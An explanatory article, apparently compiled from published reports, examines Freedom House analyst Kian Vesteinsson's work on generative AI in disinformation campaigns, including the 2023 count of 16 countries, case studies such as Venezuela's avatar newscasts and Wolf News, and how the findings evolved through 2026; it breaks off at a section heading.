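# Kian Vesteinsson on generative AI as a tool for state disinformation campaigns

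## The 2023 finding and how it was counted

Kian Vesteinsson studies how governments control and manipulate what people read and write online. He works for Freedom House, a US nonprofit dating to 1941 (TIME, 2023) that publishes yearly assessments of political and civil liberties around the world. One of these, Freedom on the Net, scores human rights online country by country. The 2023 edition focused on artificial intelligence. In its main essay, *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) reported that people had already used generative AI to distort political or social information in at least 16 countries. At the time, Allie Funk was Freedom House's research director for technology and democracy, and Adrian Shahbaz was its vice president of research and analysis.

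Vesteinsson is a senior research analyst at Freedom House. According to his staff biography there, *Kian Vesteinsson*, he manages research and writes for Freedom on the Net, and earlier covered Asia and sub-Saharan Africa for it. He came from Human Rights Watch, where he was senior law and tech policy officer in the general counsel's office and concentrated on surveillance in the United States. Before that he worked on digital privacy and police technology at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Just Security's author page, *Kian Vesteinsson*, credits him with leading Freedom House's research on human rights online. He also co-wrote the 2022 and 2024 editions of Freedom on the Net. He has spent his career documenting abuses, and the count of 16 is similar work, since it records that something happened in a country.

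Generative AI means models that produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, and an influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shape what a public believes or does. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered, usually with AI, to convincingly show something that did not happen. Generative AI and deepfakes only partly overlap, since a chatbot can write fake comments, which are not deepfakes, and an editor can fake a video without AI.

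### How Freedom House makes the report

The 2023 edition covered 70 countries, home to 88 percent of the world's internet users. Its coverage period ran from June 2022 to May 2023. More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed. Freedom House scores each country from 0 (least free) to 100, using 21 indicators. Obstacles to access account for 25 points, limits on content for 35 and violations of users' rights for 40.

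The booklet edition of Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the scoring procedure. Staff invite at least one researcher or organisation per country and train them in the method. The researchers submit a draft report, then meet others from their region to criticise and adjust the proposed scores. Staff then edit and fact-check every country report and review all the scores again, so that they are roughly comparable across countries. Google, Amazon and the US State Department were among the funders; Freedom House states that donors do not influence its findings.

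One of the 21 indicators, worth up to four points, concerns whether the government "or other powerful actors" control or manipulate online sources of information to advance a favoured interest. The researchers work from six subquestions, on matters such as false statements through official channels, covert smear campaigns and bribes to online journalists. None of the six mentions generative AI. The closest covers automated systems that amplify favoured narratives, which would include older kinds of bot. Funk and colleagues wrote that this indicator had fallen further on average over the previous ten years than any other in the project, so the decline was well under way before generative AI chatbots were available.

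The figure of 16 comes from a tally of documented cases that Freedom House staff assembled for the essay, not directly from this scoring process. According to Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023), the organisation picked out several ways in which AI had made digital repression worse, then collected information on them across the 70 countries. Staff drew on the country reports, their own research and outside work, including the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database and the investigations of Graphika, a firm that studies online networks. An incident in the tally may well have affected a country's manipulation score too, but the tally and the scores are separate. The published methodology sets no threshold for how sure staff had to be that a clip or picture came from a model.

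### Sixteen countries and forty-seven

Funk and colleagues stated the finding in two ways. In the list of key findings, they wrote that AI was used "to sow doubt, smear opponents, or influence public debate". In the body of the essay, they wrote that tools that can generate images, text or audio were used "to distort information on ...". The second version is better because nearly all political speech aims to influence public debate, so the first, read literally, would include a lot of harmless campaigning.

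The authors also found progovernment commentators in at least 47 of the 70 countries, double the number a decade earlier. These are people or firms who use deceitful or covert means to push a government's line online, and they may be officials, hired contractors or party loyalists. This count is better documented than the count of 16 countries for AI use. Progovernment commentators are one of nine practices that Freedom House tracks as Key Internet Controls, and the booklet has a table in which a coloured cell marks each country with at least one occurrence. The table has no column for AI use. The authors also gave no earlier figure to compare with the 16, so it shows the level for one year but no trend.

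The count of 47 covers commentators who by definition have government backing, whereas a country could be among the 16 because an opposition politician, a campaign team or an unidentified person used AI. The 16 are therefore not simply the countries among the 47 that had adopted AI. The two groups surely overlap, since without any overlap they would account for 63 of only 70 countries, but the essay gives no figure for the overlap.

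Each country also counts once, regardless of how much material was produced, how many people saw it, or whether anyone believed it. Nigeria is included because of a manipulated audio clip, and Kyrgyzstan because a group reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated bot network that created 150 fake profiles a day. The wording is also unclear about campaigns that cross borders. An operation that promotes the Chinese Communist Party to viewers in the United States could put China, the United States, or both on the list.

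The written report counts 16 countries, but two of the people who made the count described the figure less precisely in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview that Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press published on the day of the report's release. Funk gave the figures of 47 and 16 and described the latter as "16 different examples in countries", and Vesteinsson also spoke of "16 examples". The number of examples has to be higher than 16, because the essay describes several incidents from the United States alone.

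The report does not list the 16 countries, and the full list cannot be reconstructed from the essay and its infographic. The essay and infographic describe clear AI use in seven countries: Pakistan, Nigeria, the United States, Brazil, France, Kyrgyzstan and Venezuela, where state media circulated videos with AI avatars (computer-generated presenters who read out a script that the user supplies). Two more cases are doubtful. In Ethiopia, organisations disagreed over whether someone had used AI to manipulate a set of recordings. In India, a state official dismissed leaked audio of himself as machine-made, but independent researchers found at least one of the clips authentic. The Indian case may not involve any AI use, but it is an example of the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake when fakes are known to be common.

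That leaves at least seven countries unnamed, or nine if the doubtful pair is not counted as named. The remaining names would have to come from the country-specific data behind the essay, which Freedom House says readers can download from the project's website, or from the 70 country reports. The booklet's table shows a total of 16 in the column for deliberate disruption of networks, but its match with the AI figure is a coincidence. That total refers to the countries, at least 16 of them, where governments restricted internet connectivity that year.

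### Why the authors thought the number too low

Funk and colleagues called their tally "likely an undercount". They argued that researchers, journalists and fact-checkers have trouble confirming that a piece of content came from a model, partly because many of the companies involved do not require labels.

When Hendrix asked for examples, Vesteinsson, too, began by saying there were "likely more" than the 16. He said AI-generated images and other media were hard to identify because of the lack of watermarking, which builds a hidden signal into a generator's output so that software can recognise it later. He added that it was becoming harder to tell a person's writing from a chatbot's. He called the undercount "the limitation of the research that's possible into this".

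This argument is persuasive for text. Six of the seven countries with clear cases were counted because of a picture, a voice or a video, and the only exception is the Kyrgyz bot network. A fake recording of a presidential candidate attracts fact-checkers within days, while a few hundred machine-written comments under a news story go unnoticed. Operators are unlikely to have ignored the cheapest and least visible use of the technology, so the tally probably leans towards the kinds of fakery that people notice.

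Difficulty with detection can also produce false positives. If fact-checkers cannot reliably recognise AI output, they will sometimes apply the label to genuine or hand-edited material, and the Ethiopian dispute shows how unclear such cases can be. The authors did not discuss false positives in connection with their count. Missed cases very likely outnumber mistaken ones because covert text easily escapes notice, but this is a judgement about plausibility that the published figures cannot confirm.

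The essay mentions a second obstacle, the difficulty of tracing AI-made content to a specific creator. This does not by itself lower the count of 16 countries, because the tally never required a known culprit. An anonymous clip counts as much as one from a ministry's own account. But the difficulty does prevent anyone from using the list of countries where AI fakery occurred to identify the states that practised it, which is what a reader interested in state disinformation would want to know.

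In addition to the undercount, the authors gave two reasons why actual use may still have been modest. Governments and the private firms they employ need time to work a new technology into their routines, and the early dominance of English-language tools may have slowed adoption in the rest of the world. The release dates of ChatGPT and Google's Bard support these explanations, since both came out during the coverage period and operators had only months to use them before it ended. Freedom House's infographic described the technology during the year under review as "slowly beginning to enhance" distortion campaigns. The more dramatic statement in the key findings, that generative AI "threatens to supercharge" these campaigns, is a forecast.

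Poor detection hides existing cases, while slow adoption means there are fewer cases to find. If a later count were higher, the rise could therefore reflect better detection, wider use or both.

### How the claim changed in the press

Freedom House worded its announcement of the report carefully. In its press release, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023), it first stated that governments in at least 47 countries deployed commentators. Two sentences later, it stated that the new technology "was utilized in at least 16 countries", without specifying who used it. Its follow-up article the next day, *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023), follows the same pattern.

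Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook* misstated the finding in two ways. It said Freedom House had found that political leaders in at least 16 countries had deployed deepfakes, and the sentence then ran on into a direct quotation from the key findings, which made the whole claim look like Freedom House's own. Funk and colleagues gave no count of political leaders, and they did not name who made the Nigerian audio clip or a French image of police violence. Their tally also included tools that generate text, so it was not limited to deepfakes.

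Gizmodo's mistake is partly understandable, because the paragraph containing the figure of 16 sits under a heading that begins "Creating deepfakes". The cases at the top of the article also involve politicians: the former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan, and the rival campaigns of Donald Trump and Ron DeSantis for the Republican nomination. But Khan was out of office and in open conflict with a military-backed establishment when he posted his video, and Trump and DeSantis were competing in a primary. A reader who sees "political leaders in 16 countries" under a headline about dictators and remembers it as "16 governments" is far from the original finding. Gizmodo later amended the article to clarify the role of Synthesia, whose software produced the Venezuelan presenters, but kept the sentence about the 16 leaders.

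## The cases, sorted by who was behind them

Gizmodo was wrong about who had used the technology. Looking at the individual cases, rather than only the total of 16 countries, partly corrects that error, because fact-checkers, journalists and private investigators traced several of the cases back towards a source.

### State media and a state-aligned network

In February 2023 a YouTube channel called House of News Español posted a handful of short reports that portrayed Venezuela as recovering. The presenters spoke English with American accents, over Spanish subtitles. Vice reported that one of them, Noah, asked whether Venezuela was "really as destroyed as the media has claimed for years" and described a booming carnival season. About half of his two-minute video showed a phone on which someone listed holiday package prices in Spanish. A second presenter, Daren, said that baseball fans at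 a tournament in Caracas had spent $10 million on tickets and $7 million on food. The figures were surprising, according to El País' *They’re not TV anchors, they’re avatars* (2023), because the government had not even revealed what it had paid for two new stadiums.

Noah and Daren were avatars from the catalogue of Synthesia, a London company that creates them from footage of paid actors. A subscription cost about $30 a month, and a video took no more than ten minutes to make, according to The Irish Times (2023).

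According to Caracas Chronicles' *Machine Learning From the Revolution* (2023), the clips ran as advertisements on YouTube. Minor pro-government personalities then shared them on Twitter and TikTok as praise from the foreign press, and hosts on the state broadcaster, Venezolana de Televisión (VTV), later played them on air straight from the tweets. One VTV presenter told viewers that people were discussing the baseball figures "in the United States and a large part of Latin America", according to AFP's *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials* (2023). Funk and colleagues wrote that state media distributed the videos on social media, but Vice describes the clips moving mainly from social media to state television.

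The carnival video had 270,000 views on YouTube when Vice wrote about it, and one attacking the opposition leader Juan Guaidó had over 100,000. The fact-checking site Misbar (2023) put the combined total at nearly 716,000. Some of these views presumably came from paid advertising, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people chose to watch.

Cazadores de Fake News, a Caracas group that monitors misinformation, first drew attention to the channel. Synthesia then banned the customer and reported the channel to YouTube, which suspended five accounts in March. Synthesia also prohibited all news-style content, added a digital watermark and tightened its review of each video. It had already claimed to screen everything and to reject political material. In an earlier case, its avatars had urged support for the military regime in Burkina Faso. Its chief executive told Vice afterward that such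 scripts contain no explicit language and that moderators need a deep understanding of the context to catch them. A script about full hotels at carnival would be hard to catch for the same reasons.

The customer's identity is much less clear. El País called the campaign "state-sponsored", but Adrián González, who directs Cazadores de Fake News, told Vice that he could not directly attribute the videos to President Nicolás Maduro's government. Maduro denied involvement, saying, "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence."

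Nisos, a commercial intelligence firm, published the most detailed investigation, *Venezuelan Marketing Specialist Behind AI-Generated Journalists Linked to Known Disinformation Network* (2023). Its researchers concluded that a private marketer in Venezuela had "likely" run the channel. Their best evidence was a video that the marketer had published under their own name several days before the House of News version, with the same wording about the baseball tournament. The researchers also pointed to similarities between logos, which is weaker evidence. The marketer's employer had held at least three contracts with a state-linked mining company, and the marketer and a former social media director of the communications ministry followed each other online. Nisos found no direct tie between the channel and the government. These facts are equally consistent with a covert government commission,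 a loyalist acting alone, or a marketer hoping to win official work.

In his interview with Hendrix, Vesteinsson said that plausible-looking avatars posing as an international outlet and praising an economy in free fall "could meaningfully shape people's perceptions of what's going on". María Virginia Marín, who heads the Venezuelan monitoring group ProBox, told The Irish Times that a viewer who hears an apparent foreign reporter describe a recovery may wonder whether it is real and just has not reached them. González added that Venezuelans tend not to notice the broken English that gives the videos away to outsiders.

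None of them offered evidence that the videos had changed anyone's mind, and nobody appears to have surveyed viewers. Nisos judged that the channel "did not generate significant influence", although it published no measurement of opinion either. Venezuelans could also check the claims against what they paid for groceries. Vesteinsson's use of "could" is fair, but the effect was probably small.

A later Venezuelan campaign used human presenters and drew about 45 times as many views as House of News, so a shortage of AI presenters does not seem to have limited the earlier channel's audience. In 2026, more than 50 YouTube videos promoting the interim president, Delcy Rodríguez, drew 32 million views, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Coordinated YouTube campaign aims to legitimize image of Venezuela's Delcy Rodríguez*. Actors and models based in Argentina played the journalists, and some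 could imitate the accent of the country their newscast supposedly came from. The campaign also had at least 30 websites, which published more than 11,000 articles in a month. Domain records described in Caracas Chronicles' *The Network of Fake News Sites Amplifying Delcy* (2026) list an Argentine political communications firm as the registrant of several of the sites.

Wolf News, another invented broadcaster, used anchors from the same Synthesia catalogue to promote the interests of the Chinese Communist Party. It appeared in late 2022, a few months before House of News. The main source is Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, which describes two videos, between one and a half and three minutes long, on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In one, an anchor accused the US government of "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric" about gun violence. In the other, an anchor stressed how much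 the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. Fake accounts spread the videos. The scripts were full of grammatical errors, and no video that Graphika identified had more than 300 views.

Graphika's analysts initially thought the anchors were hired actors. They ran reverse image searches and found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos in several languages. In an advertisement for freight brokers, the male anchor introduced himself as Mr. Cruise and said he was an avatar. Both faces were in the catalogue on Synthesia's website, so the anchors were almost certainly Synthesia avatars.

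The link to a government is weaker. Graphika attributed the videos to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese spam network it had been exposing since 2019, because accounts in that network promoted them. Graphika called the operation "state-aligned", which describes whose interests the videos served. It did not identify who ran the accounts or paid for the subscription.

### Politicians and their campaigns

Protests broke out across Pakistan on 9 May 2023 after the authorities arrested Imran Khan, the former prime minister. Two days later the chief executive of a technology website posted an image of a woman standing defiantly in front of riot police. He later told Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking group, that he had made it with the image generator Midjourney, inspired by a real incident in Lahore. Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, posted the image on its official Facebook page, and other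 users spread it on Twitter and TikTok. On 19 May Khan posted a video tribute to the women protesters that ended with the image.

The rest of that video consisted of clips and photographs of the clashes, according to The Express Tribune's *Imran under fire for using AI-generated photo to boost narrative* (2023). Funk and colleagues overstated the case by calling the whole thing "an AI-generated video". In the interview, Vesteinsson more accurately described a clip that "featured AI generated imagery". The French broadcaster France 24 exposed the picture as AI-generated, and Soch Fact Check pointed to a distorted hand and to helmets that Pakistani forces do not wear. The date falls within the coverage period, which ended on 31 May.

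The best-known American example falls outside it. On 5 June 2023 an account called DeSantis War Room posted a 44-second video on Twitter attacking Donald Trump for his record with Anthony Fauci, who had led the US government's response to COVID-19. According to Malashenko's *Images Do NOT Show Trump Hugging Fauci* (2023), a political operative of Ron DeSantis had started the account the previous August. The video included a collage of three real photographs of Trump and Fauci from March 2020 and three apparently AI-generated pictures of them embracing. Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci* (2023) recounts that AFP identified the fakes within days from signs such as blurred hair and nonsensical lettering on the backdrop. The generator that produced them is unknown. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, called the mixture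 "particularly sneaky" because the real pictures lent credibility to the false ones. The post was still online on 13 June.

Trump's contribution falls within the period. In late May he released a two-minute recording that mocked DeSantis's glitch-ridden campaign launch on Twitter. Gizmodo's *Trump Trolls DeSantis and Musk With a Hitler Deepfake* lists Elon Musk, Dick Cheney, Adolf Hitler and Satan among the apparently cloned voices. Trump's campaign first uploaded the recording to the video site Rumble, so nobody had to expose who was behind it, and it then spread to Instagram and elsewhere. It fits the broad wording of Freedom House's key finding because it used generative AI to ridicule an opponent, but it is hardly disinformation, since a campaign launch attended by Satan is plainly fictional.

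The United States would stay on the list of 16 even without the DeSantis video. Funk and colleagues also cited Trump's clip and a manipulated video from February 2023 in which President Biden appeared to make transphobic remarks. In April, the Republican National Committee released an advertisement with AI images of imagined disasters in a second Biden term. The parties or campaigns behind most of the American material published it openly. Trump and DeSantis targeted each other, while the February video and the committee's advertisement targeted Biden.

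### Clips without a known author

On 24 February 2023, the day before Nigeria's presidential election, an audio file began to circulate in which three opposition politicians seemed to be planning to rig the vote. The voices were supposedly those of Atiku Abubakar, the People's Democratic Party's candidate, his running mate Ifeanyi Okowa, and the governor of Sokoto state. The Nigerian fact-checker CDD Fact Check judged the file doctored in *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections*. Shibayan (2023) reached the same conclusion in *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*, published the day the file appeared.

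"Doctored" does not necessarily mean that AI was involved. The Nigerian newspaper Leadership quoted Atiku's spokesman as saying that someone had cut up speeches the three men had given since the previous year and joined the pieces together, which an editor could do with ordinary audio software. Ndubuisi Ekekwe, a Lagos technology expert, said in The Conclave's *Technology expert explains how Atiku, Okowa, and Tambuwal’s voices were cloned* that the voices were AI clones. Funk and colleagues called the clip "AI-manipulated" and did not mention the disagreement. If the spokesman was right, counting Nigeria among the 16 would require another example.

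The spokesman blamed both the ruling All Progressives Congress and the Labour Party, another opposition party. Either could have gained from the clip. Freedom House's *Nigeria*, the country report for that year, describes disinformation that "state-affiliated groups and powerful political actors" coordinated during the election. A source close to the government is therefore plausible, but the report does not show who made the clip. In the interview, Vesteinsson said that the clip had threatened to inflame a sensitive situation in a country with a history of election violence. He did not say who was behind it or that it had led to violence.

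His Brazilian example has even less detail. He told Hendrix that before the presidential runoff of October 2022, a deepfake video circulated that falsely depicted a trusted news outlet showing the incumbent, Jair Bolsonaro, ahead in the polls. He did not name the outlet, the tool or the maker, and he gave no audience figure. The video favoured Bolsonaro, but a supporter would have had the same motive to make it as someone in his office.

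### True recordings called fake

Palanivel Thiagarajan, an Indian official and prominent figure in the ruling party of Tamil Nadu state, dismissed leaked audio of himself as machine-made. The recordings caused a political controversy in April 2023 and captured him disparaging his colleagues, according to Funk et al. Independent researchers contradicted his denial for at least one of the clips.

This is an example of the liar's dividend. A politician who denies a genuine recording is more likely to be believed if listeners think fakes are common. The denial sounds desperate to listeners who believe that one leaked recording in a thousand is fake, but those who believe the figure is one in five have a reason to suspend judgement about the same recording. Denying a clip takes a moment and no software, while researchers may need days or weeks to test it. Funk and colleagues did not report whether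 the people of Tamil Nadu believed Thiagarajan, so his case is evidence that politicians try the tactic, but little evidence of how well it works.

A dispute in Ethiopia the same month is harder to classify. After a member of the ruling Prosperity Party was killed in the Amhara region, state-affiliated media released audio that purportedly tied a militia to the death. One organisation alleged that the audio had been manipulated with AI, and a fact-checking group then accused that organisation of being fake. If the audio was manipulated, state-affiliated media spread a deepfake to incriminate an armed opponent, which would make this one of the most serious cases in the essay. If it was genuine, the allegation of AI use was the deception, and the militia stood to benefit from the doubt it cast on real evidence.

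A proven fake can serve the same purpose. After France 24 exposed the picture in Khan's video as fake, Pakistan's information minister, Marriyum Aurangzeb, told a press conference that "no such incident occurred" and that the authorities had violated nobody's rights in the crackdown. But the picture's maker had based it on an actual confrontation, and the rest of the video showed real clashes. By including one fake image, Khan gave the government an excuse to dismiss the rest of the video.

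### How many were the work of a state

No published evidence shows that a government made the fake in any of these cases. House of News is the only case in which a state outlet was shown to have spread the fake. Ethiopia would be a second if the audio turned out to be manipulated. Wolf News served Beijing's interests, but Graphika did not establish who ran it.

The true number could easily be higher than zero. González told Vice that covert operations are "designed so that there is no link that allows attribution", and a government can get that protection by hiring a marketing firm. Khan and Trump posted under their own names, so anyone could attribute the posts to them. A tally of traceable cases will therefore overrepresent politicians relative to states.

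## Vesteinsson's argument that AI makes an old practice cheaper and larger

Governments were hiring firms to hide their involvement in propaganda long before chatbots existed. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson argued in 2023 that governments already run or pay for networks that spread propaganda online, and that generative AI reduces the money and skill needed to make content, so these networks can spread more of it. Fake content does harm even after someone exposes it, because it wears down public trust and crowds out reliable reporting.

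Vesteinsson and his coauthors expected AI propaganda to become more realistic and harder to debunk. But a weaker version of their argument would hold even if machine-written posts were no more persuasive than the human-written posts they replaced.

Vesteinsson made this argument with two co-authors, and the plainest spoken version comes from Funk. In the interview with Hendrix, Funk said that generative AI "lowers the barrier to create disinformation" and that existing networks could then spread the results at scale. "It's really about that creation part," Funk added. Vesteinsson's own remarks on generative AI dealt with detection, individual cases and regulation. He came closest to comparing the effort of different methods when he discussed censorship, saying it was "a lot easier to lock up protestors" than to tell platforms how to adjust their moderation algorithms in a crisis. The reasoning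 is similar, since a government will use whichever method takes the least effort, old or new.

The transcript wrongly attributes at least two remarks by the interviewer, Hendrix, to Vesteinsson, so anyone quoting Vesteinsson from it should check who is speaking. In one, Hendrix mentions attending a Stanford conference on online safety. In the other, he says that AI "generally grabs the headline in this report" and asks the guests about older forms of censorship.

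### Networks for hire

When Freedom House launched Freedom on the Net in 2011, governments mostly manipulated online discussion by hand. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025), in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet*, recalled that a government-funded public relations agency in Bahrain had created online personas for nonexistent journalists. House of News did the same with avatars twelve years later. In 2014 the Ethiopian government secretly paid bloggers to post favourable articles and rebut its critics.

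By 2023 a market had developed for this work. Funk and colleagues described a Russian network, Cyber Front Z, that used Telegram to direct commentators to share hundreds of posts a day on other platforms. Before Nigeria's 2023 election, one influencer reportedly received up to $45,000 to spread false stories linking candidates with militants or separatists. Funk told Hendrix that Kyrgyzstan hires high-school students. Outsourcing hides a government's role and gives it access to audiences and techniques that its own staff may lack.

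Funk and colleagues' example from the expensive end of the market is Team Jorge, an Israeli firm that Andrzejewski (2023), in *Team Jorge*, exposed for the journalism consortium Forbidden Stories. Undercover reporters recorded its members pitching disinformation campaigns, hacking and blackmail, according to Daily Maverick's *Hacks, bots and blackmail* (2023). The members claimed to have worked on dozens of presidential elections, for fees in the millions of dollars. The reporters verified that the group could access the messaging accounts of important political targets and run social media campaigns through fake accounts. In Mexico, Funk and colleagues wrote, the firm spread material that cast doubt on allegations of torture, kidnapping and falsified evidence against a former head of the country's criminal investigations unit.

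Team Jorge controlled around 30,000 fake profiles in 2022, according to the development magazine D+C. Its software, Advanced Impact Media Solutions, could turn a few keywords into positive, negative or neutral posts in any language. Alberto Escorcia, a Mexican specialist in digital disinformation who took part in the investigation, told the magazine that the group's methods were "old, but effective and therefore profitable".

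So at least one firm had automated its writing before most people had used a chatbot. This supports the view of Funk and colleagues that AI extends an existing practice, but it also suggests that people with small budgets, such as a local party or a minor official, gain most from a tool that writes and translates for almost nothing. A client who can pay millions for fake accounts and hacked messages already had enough text, and a language model supplies neither the accounts nor the hacks. Funk and colleagues wrote that generative AI had "lowered the barrier of entry to the disinformation market", and this is probably the strongest part of their cost argument. They were less specific about distribution, which they expected operators to get from "existing networks". A newcomer without a network would still have to build or rent one.

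### Harm after exposure

Funk and colleagues give an example from Turkey's 2023 elections. A widely circulated video spliced clips together to show an outlawed Kurdish militant group supporting the opposition's presidential candidate, Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan promoted it as substantially true, even though he appeared to acknowledge that it might be doctored. The case shows that exposure does not always stop a fake, but it doesn't show that AI made anything worse, because clips can be spliced with ordinary editing software. Funk and colleagues use it partly to argue that new tools "may never replace" older tactics entirely.

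Sexual deepfakes are a better example. Someone used AI-manipulated pornographic videos to discredit the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub as early as 2018, and the American disinformation expert Nina Jankowicz became a target during the 2023 edition's coverage period. The authors said fakes could lead journalists and activists to censor themselves. Sexual deepfakes can do this without deceiving anyone, since viewers can share a video they know is fake, and the woman it depicts may withdraw from public life even if few people believe it.

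Fabricated stories crowd out real news through volume. People who spend an evening arguing over a fabricated story have less time for real news, even if most of them conclude that the story is false. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, report that researchers who track Russian fabrications about Ukraine's president also study this kind of influence, which aims to change what people talk about more than what they believe. Funk and colleagues did not provide measurements of lost trust or displaced reporting. Their claim that even exposed deepfakes "contribute to a decaying information space" is plausible, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

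### Taiwan's election of January 2024

*Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025) collects three case studies on AI and elections for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit in Washington. Vesteinsson alone wrote the one on Taiwan, where voters chose a new president and legislature on 13 January 2024.

One of the campaigns he described smeared the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, who could not run again because of term limits. It centered on an ebook titled "Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen". AI-generated news anchors featured prominently, and a network of fake accounts promoted the book across a range of platforms. Vesteinsson credited the analysis to Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies influence operations. The group had found that AI content in the election was usually one part of a wider campaign that also used more conventional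 tactics.

Doublethink Lab also noticed that operators were turning to video after relying mainly on text and memes. This fits the cost argument. Video used to require a presenter, a camera and an editor, so one would expect cheap generation to change behaviour most in that format.

Vesteinsson went further in his key findings, writing that AI avatars "bolstered the reach" of rumours about Taiwanese officials. His account of the Tsai campaign gives no audience figures, so there is less evidence for this than for how the campaign was put together. He was more cautious about the vote itself, and thought that disinformation campaigns, which had concentrated on longer-term themes such as distrust of the United States, might have had less impact on electoral participation. Several of the rumours he described had no stated connection to AI, including one that eggs the government had helped import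 were poisoned or carcinogenic. Another, about a huge payment to Paraguay for public housing, apparently began with a manipulated photo of a memo.

The case study also describes people who spread propaganda for money, whether or not they care about its message. Vesteinsson quoted Jason Liu, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now: "You click and earn money." Junk news sites publish large amounts of material to collect advertising revenue, and some content creators repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, knowingly or not. Cheap content may matter more to these sites and creators than to a government, which can afford writers. A site that earns very little per article might publish a story only if writing it costs almost nothing. Vesteinsson did not state this link, but it follows easily from the argument he signed in 2023.

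Laura Zommer, a fact-checker who wrote the volume's case study of Mexico, found that AI use in the country's 2024 campaign "was not as extensive or revolutionary as many had predicted". Vesteinsson and two Freedom House colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion about elections around the world.

### How the position changed after 2023

The 2023 essay contains two forecasts that are easy to confuse. The first is that propaganda networks would "undoubtedly" rely more on AI tools in the coming years, which is a claim about adoption. The second is that generative AI "threatens to supercharge" disinformation campaigns, which most readers would take as a claim about effect. The heading of the relevant section, "Generative AI Supercharges Disinformation", omits the cautious "threatens to".

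Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker (2024) reported in *The Struggle for Trust Online* that people had "frequently" used generative AI to create false and misleading content. Before Rwanda's July 2024 election, for example, a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images in support of President Paul Kagame. But as far as the researchers could tell, the technology had not yet "dramatically enhanced the impact" of influence operations. Campaigns that used it seemed to have made very little difference to election results.

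Part of that evidence came from OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published in May 2024. Over the previous three months, the company had closed accounts belonging to five operations. Two were Russian, one was Chinese, one was Iranian, and one was run by STOIC, a company in Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, translate and proofread, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and fix computer code. This let them produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have alone. Some also generated replies to their own posts to make the posts look popular.

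All five operations mixed AI material with older kinds of content, such as handwritten posts and copied memes. None attracted much of a real audience. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure from the Brookings Institution, and none scored above 2. A score of 2 means an operation was active on several platforms but did not spread to authentic communities. Some operators also carelessly published the models' refusal messages.

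OpenAI has an interest in reporting that its product did little damage, and it could describe only the operations it had caught. Still, its disclosure is good evidence for the forecast about adoption. One of the Russian operations was Doppelganger, which mimics Western news outlets. Funk and colleagues had discussed it in 2023 as an example of outsourced propaganda, without mentioning AI. By May 2024, OpenAI had found people working for it using its models to write comments in five languages and turn news articles into Facebook posts. The Chinese operation was Spamouflage, the network that had promoted Wolf News. Both were existing networks that had adopted a new tool, as predicted, but they had not yet gained an audience by using it.

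The 2024 report gave reasons not to treat this as settled. It repeated that adoption takes time and described a "major research gap" in detecting campaigns and identifying AI use within them. The gap was widening because researchers were losing access to data. X had banned nearly all automated collection of data from its site in September 2023, and in August 2024 Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that let researchers follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers without this data will find fewer successful campaigns even if the actual number has not fallen.

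In the 2025 edition, Vesteinsson and Baker wrote that AI had already helped automate influence operations, "lowering their cost and increasing their efficiency". They gave examples but no figures for prices or working hours. According to OpenAI, a network of bots used ChatGPT before Ghana's December 2024 election to write messages promoting the governing New Patriotic Party. Imitation news sites often used AI to mass-produce articles so that they would look like large, established outlets. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy likewise found in *Cheap Tricks* (November 2025) that AI-enabled campaigns were producing content faster and on a larger scale.

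This does not contradict the 2024 judgement, since an operation can become much cheaper and still fail to find an audience. Vesteinsson and Baker made a stronger claim about the tensions that followed a terrorist attack in Kashmir in April 2025. They wrote that influencers and commenters linked to the Indian and Pakistani governments posted waves of inflammatory AI-generated content, "drowning out reliable sources of news and information". The 2023 essay had predicted harm of this kind. They gave no figures for how much reliable news people missed, and much of the reach presumably came from the influencers' existing followings.

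*Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) is the first of the four editions with Vesteinsson as its only author. It can't extend the series because it covered 38 countries, with coverage of 34 others paused. Freedom House probably paused that coverage because it had lost funding. In Iyer and Hendrix (2025), *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, Vesteinsson said that after the US government cancelled Freedom House's funding in 2025, the organization had to end its long-standing contracts with researchers and rework the project.

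Freedom House found progovernment commentators in 47 countries in 2023, more than the 38 countries in its whole 2026 sample, so the counts for the two years can't be compared directly. Percentages would not be comparable either, because staff chose the 38 countries to represent a range of regions, regimes and types of internet control. The 2026 essay also gives no count of countries where people used AI to manipulate information. Its section on AI is about regulation, and Vesteinsson neither updated the cost argument nor withdrew it.

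### Products with legitimate uses

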